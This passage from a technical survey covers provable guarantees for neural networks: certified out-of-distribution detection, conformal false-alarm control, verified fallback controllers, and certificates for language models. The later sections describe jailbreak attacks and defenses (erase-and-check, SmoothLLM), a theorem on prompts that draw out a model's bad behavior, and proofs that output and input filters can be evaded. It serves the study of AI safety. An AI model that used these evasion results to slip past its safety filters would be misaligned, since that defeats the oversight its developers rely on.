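p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in)·p(x|in) + (λ/M)·p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ·p(x|out)],

where p(y|x, in) is the ordinary classifier's answer and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Where the familiar density dominates, the formula returns nearly the ordinary answer. Where the unfamiliar density dominates, every class gets a probability close to 1/M. If r is the ratio p(x|in)/(λ·p(x|out)), the confidence can't exceed

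(1 + M·r) / (M·(1 + r)),

however confident the ordinary classifier is.

Both densities are sums of bell-shaped bumps, and CCU requires every bump in the unfamiliar density to be wider than every bump in the familiar one. Far from the data, the narrower bumps fade faster, so r tends to zero. In an example with one input variable, ten classes and λ = 1, each density has a single bump centered at 0, with width 1 for familiar inputs and width 2 for unfamiliar inputs. Then r = 2e^(−3d²/8) at distance d from the center. The formula limits confidence to 70% at the center, 38% at a distance of 2, and 10.4% at a distance of 4, close to the 10% that represents complete uncertainty.

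The same calculation can cover a whole ball of radius R if we assume the worst case, with every familiar bump R closer to the ball's center than it is and every unfamiliar bump R further away. The regions Meinke and Hein searched around the noise images were balls in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 11% for ten classes. CCU raised the classification error from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

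CCU therefore removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. But most photographs are much closer to the training data than random noise is. A photograph of a chimpanzee resembles one of a dog, for example, and the simple density estimates give no useful guarantee for such images.

### Proving low confidence around an unfamiliar image

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, addressed these closer images with a training method called GOOD. It uses interval propagation to bound the network's confidence when every pixel of an unfamiliar image may change by up to ε. If u_kl is an upper bound on how far the score of class k can exceed that of class l, then the confidence is at most

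max over k of 1 / Σ_l e^(−u_kl).

With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most 15.5%. If the gap can reach 5, the limit is 94%, which guarantees almost nothing. GOOD trains the network to keep these limits low on a collection of unrelated images. For one chimpanzee photograph, it guaranteed that confidence would stay below 22.7% if no pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained with CCU or outlier exposure became overconfident under changes of that size.

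The guaranteed AUC replaces the confidence on each unfamiliar image with its proven upper bound. For a network trained on house numbers, it was between 97.3% and 99.8% on four unfamiliar datasets when each pixel could change by up to 0.03, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. The method was less successful when familiar and unfamiliar images were hard to separate. A network trained on handwritten digits had a measured AUC of 99.0% against letters it had never seen, but a guaranteed AUC of only 3.3%, though in that test each pixel could change by up to 0.3, ten times as much.

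GOOD also needed fairly shallow networks, since interval bounds become loose in deep ones, and these classified photographs less accurately than modern networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the problem by separating the two tasks. Their method, ProoD, trains a small network to estimate p(in|x), the probability that the input is familiar, and combines it with a classifier of any design:

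p(y|x) = p(y|x, in)·p(in|x) + (1/K)·(1 − p(in|x)),

where K is the number of classes. No class probability can exceed 1, so one only has to bound the small network. If p(in|x) stays below 0.2 throughout a region and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%.

The small network also lowers confidence far from the data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU signals entering that layer are never negative. If at least one of those signals keeps growing along a ray, the output falls without limit and p(in|x) tends to zero. This condition held in every case the researchers checked.

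They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD's true worst case lies between the last two figures, so its bound is very tight. On CIFAR-100, however, its guaranteed AUC was between 9% and 23%.

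The guarantee depends on how common the designers assume unfamiliar inputs to be. The small network is trained as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, which makes it cautious. The designers can adjust this by adding a constant Δ to its output before converting it to a probability. For CIFAR-10 they used Δ = 3, which corresponds to about 20 familiar inputs for each unfamiliar one. For the earlier example of one unfamiliar input in 1,000, Δ would be about 6.9. If the small network's output is at most −4 around some image, the confidence bound for ten classes is 12% with no shift, 34% with Δ = 3, and 95% with Δ = 6.9. An assumption that suits ordinary use can therefore make the certificate nearly worthless.

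A deployed detector also has to use one threshold, while the AUC averages over all of them. Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could prove a useful limit on how many unfamiliar images a detector would miss under attack when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Certificates for a set of test images also don't limit confidence on the next unfamiliar image. That image has its own bound, which may be loose, and at run time it has no label marking it as unfamiliar.

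*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) measures the distance from an input's internal signals to the nearest training example. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to decide whether the distance is too great. The paper proves that this test detects adversarial inputs if the alteration exceeds a minimum size, whereas GOOD and ProoD give guarantees for alterations up to a maximum size.

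### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

Better training can't fully remove the limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) considered a learner that sees only familiar examples. They call detection learnable for a class of situations if, as the number of examples grows, some procedure approaches the lowest error its available rules allow. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the class.

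Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable across every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose readings from faulty sensors have the same distribution as readings from working ones, and a share α of all readings come from faulty sensors. The best rule is to accept everything if α is below one half and to reject everything otherwise, so the lowest possible error is the smaller of α and 1 − α. A learner trained only on readings from working sensors can't determine α. If it accepts everything and α is 0.9, its error is 90% instead of the 10% it would get by rejecting everything.

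A learner can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are serial numbers drawn from an extremely long list, and every unfamiliar input is the same number, which is not on the list. Almost every new input is a number the learner has never seen. If it accepts unseen numbers, it misses the unfamiliar one, and if it rejects them, it also rejects nearly every familiar input.

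Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is unlearnable under three further conditions: the available rules have limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), each input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. For standard fully connected ReLU networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then only with a large enough network. Digital images meet the first requirement, but this gives little practical assurance, because a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible values and the theorem does not guarantee that a realistic number of examples is enough.

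Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the negative result. Even with no limit on capacity, no learner can achieve an expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation without overlap, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, this limit is 0.000999, while a system that accepts every input has an error of 0.001.

The positive results need assumptions about where the unfamiliar inputs lie:

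| Assumption | Can a detector succeed with enough familiar examples? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No overlap | No |
| No overlap, and finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes | Yes |
| No overlap, and a familiar region without dents or holes | Not with two or more variables |
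| The same, and familiar inputs do not pile up on the region's boundary | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough |

If there is a gap of more than τ, a simple rule that works is to accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. The accepted region is the union of neighborhoods from the discussion of input envelopes. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, even with only one training example, and more examples reduce its false alarms. But accepting every familiar input can require an enormous number of examples. Suppose all inputs lie in a box with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. One way to be sure of accepting every familiar input is to divide the box into cells no more than 0.1 across and collect an example in each. This takes 225 cells with two variables and about 10³³ with 20.

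Familiar examples can't confirm that the gap exists, because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected. A gap is plausible when a system that reads handwritten digits might receive photographs of scenery, but much less so when a dog classifier might receive a wolf. Fang and colleagues did not settle when detection can work for such similar inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) later proved comparable limits for detectors judged by their AUC.

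*GradPCA* (2025) also proves that every fixed detector does no better than guessing on some distribution of unfamiliar inputs. None of these theorems shows that detectors are useless in a particular application. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties, such as a gap. Anyone who claims that a detector is reliable therefore has to specify which unfamiliar inputs the claim covers.

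### False alarms can be controlled, misses cannot

Conformal calibration gives a guarantee about familiar inputs without any assumption about unfamiliar ones. The engineer sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training and calculates their scores. For a new input x, the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1),

and the system rejects x if p(x) is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

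With 99 calibration inputs, a detector can reject a new input if its score is among the five lowest of the 100. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use this approach with any detector.

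The guarantee would hold even if the score were a random number, but the detector would then catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs, the same as its false alarm rate on familiar ones. Calibration can't fix a poor score, so *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) advises choosing one that separates clean data from the outliers one expects.

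The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, about 44% of sets lead to a true false-alarm rate above 5%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a limit with a stated probability. To be at least 90% sure that the rate is no more than 5%, the system could reject only the two lowest ranks out of 100. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% and lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Very low rates need more data, because the smallest p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1). The rate of one in 9,500 from the earlier example would take about 9,500 calibration inputs.

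Bates and colleagues also control the expected share of alarms that are false, which matters more to whoever investigates the alarms. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on this share that hold simultaneously.

These guarantees fail if the calibration inputs don't represent the familiar inputs the model receives in use. Christensen and colleagues' aircraft envelope, for example, rejected far more legitimate inputs than intended because the recorded flights did not cover the whole domain. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set tend to make the test too lenient, so it raises fewer false alarms than intended but is also less able to detect unfamiliar inputs. However, false alarms can exceed the intended rate if the detector rates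 the unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set as more familiar than the truly familiar ones.

Some detectors keep learning during use by storing inputs they have already classified, so their mistakes can corrupt later classifications. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested this in 96 settings with images, text and documents. One type of adaptive detector lost a median of 13 percentage points of AUC compared with a version that did not adapt, and over 90 points in the worst cases. A new method that restricts what the detector may store avoided these losses, and its conformal threshold kept the average false-alarm rate at 5.7%. The researchers do not claim that it detects more unfamiliar inputs.

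### A verified controller in reserve

A detector is meant to recognize inputs on which the model might fail. For a physical system, it may be easier to check whether the model's next action would be dangerous. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, is a well-known way to do this. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller with a safety proof, and a monitor that chooses between them.

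The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the verified controller can always keep the system safe. Before each step, it calculates every state that the unverified controller's command could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, it allows the command. Otherwise the verified controller takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the unverified controller does.

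Suppose a neural network drives a car toward a barrier, and the verified controller brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed of v m/s then takes v²/10 meters. The car is traveling at 20 m/s when the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second. If the barrier is 60 meters away, the command would leave the car 49.75 meters from it at 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 44.1 meters, so the monitor allows the command. If the barrier is 45 meters away, the same command would leave only 34.75 meters, so the monitor rejects it and the verified controller brakes immediately. The car stops after 40 meters, 5 meters short of the barrier.

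This guarantee holds however unreliable the network is on unfamiliar images, but it depends on the brakes and the distance measurement. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 meters to stop from 20 m/s, and neither starting position was safe. If the monitor gets the distance from a second neural network that reads camera images, the guarantee depends on how that network behaves on unfamiliar images.

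The self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe illustrates this risk. It brakes in an emergency when its object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance, so the emergency brake doesn't activate if the detector misses a pedestrian. The researchers propose a run-time check that measures conditions such as light and fog. A Bayesian network, a model of how these conditions affect one another's probabilities, combines the measurements with evidence about the data and the object detector. It estimates the probability that the detector is working safely and how uncertain that estimate is. A low estimate could trigger the fallback before the detector misses anyone, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities that engineers put into the network.

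### Keeping the table where the network is unproven

In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, the fallback can be the original table of advisories, which the neural networks compress. The table takes up 4 gigabytes and the networks 3 megabytes (Pagetti, 2023).

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid system that uses the networks where a proof shows that they reproduce the table's behavior adequately, and falls back on the table's original entries elsewhere. If the entries are spread evenly and the proof fails for 5% of them, the hybrid needs about 203 megabytes, roughly a twentieth of the original table's size.

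Because the inputs are a few numbers with known ranges, the system can check exactly whether they lie in a proven region instead of estimating how unfamiliar they are. A loose bound from the verifier only increases memory use, because the system uses the table wherever a proof is missing.

The hybrid can be no safer than the table, and matching each of the table's decisions does not show that whole encounters end safely. The approach also needs a trusted answer for every input on which the network might fail. No such table exists for camera images, and having one would make the network unnecessary.

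### When refusing is unsafe

Rejecting an input is safe only if the fallback works from the system's current state. If a collision-avoidance system rejects a sensor reading and gives no advisory, two aircraft may continue toward each other. Stopping a car is probably safe in a parking garage but may cause an accident in the fast lane of a highway. Handing control to a person doesn't help if that person needs ten seconds to understand the situation and has only three.

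Even a fallback that works can do more harm than good if false alarms are common. In the earlier example, only 950 of the 50,900 rejected inputs were unfamiliar. Suppose the model would have been wrong on half of those and right on all the familiar ones, and the fallback prevents every error. Rejection then prevents 475 errors but uses the fallback 50,900 times, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 107 times as much harm as one use of the fallback. A specialist's second look at a medical image could easily meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a highway might not.

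Alarms also tend to occur at the same time. A snowstorm can make every car in a fleet reject its camera images within minutes, which would overwhelm a control room staffed for an average day. Engineers therefore have to plan the fallback for the hour with the most alarms.

An attacker may even want the system to reject its input. Stoica and colleagues note that small changes can make a familiar input look unfamiliar, or an unfamiliar one look familiar. ProoD does not protect against the first kind of change, because its certificates cover only changes to unfamiliar images. If the fallback is to stop, an altered road sign could halt traffic without being misclassified. A fallback that continues the task more cautiously, such as driving slowly to the next exit, can reduce this risk if it does not depend on the same camera.

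## What carries over to open-ended language and what does not

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model is a function with known parameters, so in principle the methods for sensors, images and controllers apply to it too. The difficulty is that a chat assistant receives anything a person can type, while the robot-arm model in Otte's experiment receives 21 measurements.

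### Envelopes for text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ different passages of that length. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, or ten million for every passage in the training data.

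The envelopes for numerical data accept an input if it is close enough to the training examples, but there is no agreed measure of distance that places texts with similar meanings close together. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, but the second could be fatal. "Take one tablet each morning and evening" shares few words with the first instruction but means nearly the same thing. Engineers can train a second network to place texts with similar meanings near each other, but its training data also has gaps, so its distances may be wrong for the texts where the check is most needed.

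An explicit envelope is possible if the system accepts only certain texts. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues discuss limiting a model to inputs and outputs approved in advance. The provider could then check every permitted combination if there were few enough, but the model would work like a large lookup table.

### Bounds on probabilities

Every output of a language model is already bounded, because softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. In many models, a normalization layer bounds those scores too. Suppose the scores always lie between −20 and 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Then each token has a probability of at least e^(−40)/100,000, or about 4 × 10⁻²³, for any prompt.

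This bound is sound, but it doesn't help with safety. It implies that the model can produce any text with some tiny probability, including text its developers tried to prevent. Preventing harmful text requires an upper bound on its probability, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of almost exactly 1 for any token, which rules nothing out. Engineers can set the probability of chosen tokens to zero so that they never appear. But a list of forbidden tokens can't capture what a text means, since "ten" is harmless in a recipe and dangerous in the tablet instruction.

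A guarantee that limits what a model's output can mean would need a specification of that limit. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. Every evaluation therefore has to use a check that a computer can run, such as a string search, a program that analyzes code, or a trained classifier. Any guarantee then covers only the result of that check, which may be wrong about the property itself.

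### Proofs for transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. An attention head gives each token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the head gives each token j that it can attend to a score sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where q is the query of the token being processed, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

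Attention is harder for bound propagation than a ReLU layer because its scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k can each lie between 0 and 1. Their product never exceeds either one, so q and k are both valid linear upper bounds on it. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09. The bound k gives 0.1, which is nearly exact, but the bound q gives 0.9.

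The standard method always uses the same one of these two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them by writing the smaller one as q − ReLU(q − k), so that existing techniques for ReLU networks apply. They tested the method on 1,400 questions about ten sentiment classifiers, including the compact model TinyBERT, and got tighter bounds on most of them. They say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

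Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, worked out which questions about a single head are easy. Let hⱼ be the part of token j's value that matters for the specification. The head's output exceeds a limit r if

Σ e^(sⱼ)·hⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ) > r, which is the same as Σ e^(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − r) > 0.

If the query is fixed, each position contributes one term to the second sum, and a program can maximize each term separately. With 20 positions and ten permitted tokens at each, it evaluates 200 terms instead of 10²⁰ combinations. If the query's own token can change too, the program repeats the calculation for each alternative. But if the query varies and the tokens can move continuously within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens.

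Ataei tested the theory on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. With the query fixed, his bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. These results don't simply combine into a proof for the whole model, because each later layer receives a mixture of the outputs of all the earlier heads.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest whole-model results so far. Its regions are balls in embedding space, the space of vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Within a ball, each number in each vector may change by a small amount.

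| Model | Largest change | Property | Prompts or cases certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 0.002 | The likeliest next token stays ahead of the 19 runners-up | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.002 | It stays ahead of the entire vocabulary | 40% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.0005 | Heads in the second layer keep giving the most weight to the same token | 41% |

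The result for GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per sample, with inputs only eight tokens long. These figures are also not quite proofs, because they rely on sampling, which can miss the worst case. To handle several layers, the researchers replace the network with a linear approximation, estimate its error from samples, and double that estimate as a safety margin. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

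The balls are also so small that each contains only one text, the original prompt. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Running the model once would show its most likely next token for that prompt. The certificate adds a guarantee that small disturbances to the internal numbers would not change that token, which is useful for studying how the model works. For example, earlier researchers had assigned two attention heads in GPT-2 the same role. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence.

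Researchers can analyze far larger models if they consider only one exact prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues calculate bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a prompt passes a chosen check. Their program explores the tree of possible answers, starting with the most likely. If it finds that complete answers with a total probability of 70% pass the check and others with a total of 20% fail, the remaining 10% is unexplored, so the true probability of passing is between 70% and 80%. The method worked on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the largest more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. It doesn't require a neighborhood or bounds on attention, but the result applies only to that prompt.

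### Why novelty is no reason to refuse

Out-of-distribution detection sends unfamiliar inputs to a fallback. But people use a general assistant partly because it can handle requests nobody has made before, such as a birthday poem in Welsh about a particular cat. A detector that rejected every new request would have a false rejection rate close to 100%. A plainly worded request for help with a crime, however, may closely resemble thousands of texts in the training data, in which case the detector would accept it.

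Detection theory doesn't help with open-ended language either. A detector can rely on a known gap between acceptable and unacceptable inputs, but in language the two may differ by a single word.

Detecting novel inputs is more useful for a service with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers only health questions. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely an answer is under a general model and under a small model trained only on the service's topic, and relates this comparison to out-of-distribution detection. Refusing to answer is also an easier fallback than stopping a car on a highway, though it can still do harm if the user is asking what to do about an overdose.

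### Certificates around a given prompt

Other certificates start with a particular prompt and cover a set of similar ones. Balls in embedding space do this poorly. If a ball is large enough to include even one synonym, nearly all the points in it correspond to no text. The verifier must prove the property for those points too, so it may fail because of points that no prompt could produce. Zhang and colleagues also tried a region containing five paraphrases of a sentence and all blends of them. This region was up to 3,500 times wider than their balls. For a very small model, they could certify some properties of attention over it, but a sixth paraphrase could lie outside the region.

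Word-substitution certificates cover only real texts. If ten words in a prompt each have five permitted synonyms, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. Randomized smoothing avoids checking them all by running the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and taking the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, replacing a limited number of words can't change it. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) improves the certificates by filtering out altered copies whose meaning has drifted. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes that preserve the meaning shift a model's internal signals systematically, and that correcting for the shift increased the share of examples that could be certified.

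These methods assume that alterations are small, but someone trying to get a harmful answer has no need to be subtle. For this reason, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, allow an attacker to add any tokens at all, up to a maximum number d. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels texts as harmful or safe:

1. Apply the filter to the whole prompt.
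2. Remove the last token and apply the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labeled any of these versions harmful.

If someone adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. If the filter flags the original as harmful, the system must reject the longer version, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. This was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose. For d = 20, the system still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

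The method becomes slow when the added tokens can be anywhere. If they can only be at the end, 21 checks are enough for d = 20. If they can form one block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are roughly 2,000 versions to check, and if they can be scattered, there are more than 10²⁰. More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check independently flagged 1% of safe texts, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. For the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including shortened safe prompts in its training data.

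Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, start from an observation about certain attacks, which add a string of characters to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Changing a few of those characters usually makes the attack fail. Their defense randomly changes characters in N copies of the prompt, obtains an answer to each, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. They call a string k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. If α is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the defense succeeds with probability

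Σ C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The assumption that an attack always fails after k or more changes rarely holds. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate of one type of attack on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters fell gradually as the number of changes increased. After k changes it was about 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, so it never reached zero. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For k = 6, the formula gives 4.4%, so ε can be set to 5%.

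In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defense changes 24 characters at random. The probability that at least six of the changes fall in the string is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With ten copies, the defense succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

That figure is valid only if the 5% limit holds for each string separately, but the measured rate is an average over many strings. If 5% of strings survived every change and the rest always failed, the average would also be 5%. The defense would then fail against those 5% however many copies it used, and its overall success rate would be 95%. The limit also comes from known attacks, and the proof does not rule out a new attack whose strings survive changes more often.

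The table compares the neighborhoods for a prompt of 20 tokens.

| Certificate | Texts covered | A new prompt falls outside if |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in embedding space, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests | 1 | It differs by even one token |
| Synonyms for ten of the words, five for each | About 60 million | It uses any other word or sentence structure |
| Erase-and-check, up to 20 tokens added at the end | About 10¹⁰⁰ | It doesn't begin with the recognized prompt, word for word |
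| SmoothLLM | No fixed set | Its effect does not depend on a fragile string |

Erase-and-check covers an enormous number of texts, but of the 10²⁰⁰ possible texts of 40 tokens, only one in 10¹⁰⁰ begins with the given prompt. A harmful request in entirely different words has no certificate unless the filter recognizes it too.

A system could compute a new word-substitution certificate for each prompt as it arrives, but the certificate would prove only that the answer stays the same when the wording changes slightly, not that the answer is correct. If the model recommends ten tablets instead of two, a certificate covering 60 million versions of the question would show that the model gives the same dangerous advice for all of them.

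### Behavior that keeps some probability

Several theorems suggest that broader guarantees are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's distribution over texts as a mixture

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. Safety training may make α tiny without making it zero. The theorem assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. It also assumes that each further sentence of text typical of P₋ is evidence for P₋ over P₊, with an average log-likelihood ratio of more than β.

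The proof resembles Bayesian updating. Before any prompt, the odds of P₋ are about α to 1. After n sentences typical of P₋, they are roughly α·e^(βn) to 1, so for any positive α a long enough prompt makes the model behave almost entirely like P₋. A sufficient number of sentences is

(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where ε is the remaining difference from the bad behavior, on a scale from −1 to 1.

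From experiments with Llama models, the researchers estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, six sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller raises the number only to seven. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would also raise it from six to seven, because that adds log(1,000)/β to the formula.

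The mixture assumption is much stronger than assuming that bad behavior has a nonzero probability. For example, a model could write a harmful sentence with probability one in a million at every step, regardless of what came before. The theorem would not apply to this model, because it has no persistent bad component for a prompt to bring out, and no prompt could raise the probability of harm. Real models adapt to their context, and Llama 2 shifted toward the bad behavior after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. But the researchers could not extract P₋ from Llama 2, so they used a separately trained model in its place.

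### Filtering by meaning

A separate filter could inspect a model's answers in case a prompt brings out bad behavior. Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments against filters that judge the meaning of those answers. The first uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then deletes all your files is harmful only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a calculation ends. Since language models write programs, no filter can correctly judge all the code they might write.

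Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited output. Their other argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. It also treats a transformed text as forbidden if the user could recover a forbidden text from it.

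Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, there is a reversible transformation that turns a forbidden text into it. The user might know this transformation and reverse it to recover the forbidden text, so the filter must forbid the permitted text too, which is a contradiction. The filter therefore has to permit everything or nothing.

This proof depends mostly on how it defines forbidden text. Under that definition, even "good morning" is forbidden, because two people could have agreed that it stands for something dangerous. A user who needs the forbidden text to construct the transformation would learn nothing from the answer. The result covers filters that see only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to filters that also read the user's instructions.

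### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for filters that read the prompt, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of calculation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A standard example is to square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else apparently has to do all t steps.

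The proof begins with a source of harmless prompts that contain many random choices, for example between equivalent wordings. A second source replaces these choices with a puzzle whose solution is a harmful instruction. The researchers construct a model that recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of prompts. If the filter accepts the harmless prompts, it must accept nearly all the harmful ones.

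The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary language models behave this way. Ball and colleagues agree that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is still broader than the theorem supports. A developer who knows how a model works might be able to rule out hidden puzzle-solving, although someone who can only send it prompts could not.

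The assumption about speed also matters. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model instead of the filter. One answer is that a capable model could be trustworthy for judging requests but unsuitable for carrying them out.

They also prove a limit on filters that read the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model. For any model, they construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. They construct the definition of harm too, so the result doesn't cover every definition. If a simple program can recognize the harm, for example by checking for banned words, a filter works.

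### Finite contexts, provable designs and narrower promises

Every real language model has a finite context, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a computer could in principle test them all, so questions about the model's next token are decidable. But at 10¹⁸ prompts per second, testing every prompt of 20 tokens would take 10⁸² seconds. Some properties can be proved without testing every input. Gauffriau and colleagues proved one for infinitely many inputs by checking finitely many corners, because their network's output could only rise as its inputs rose. However, nobody knows a comparable structure linking the wording of a prompt to the harm in its answer.

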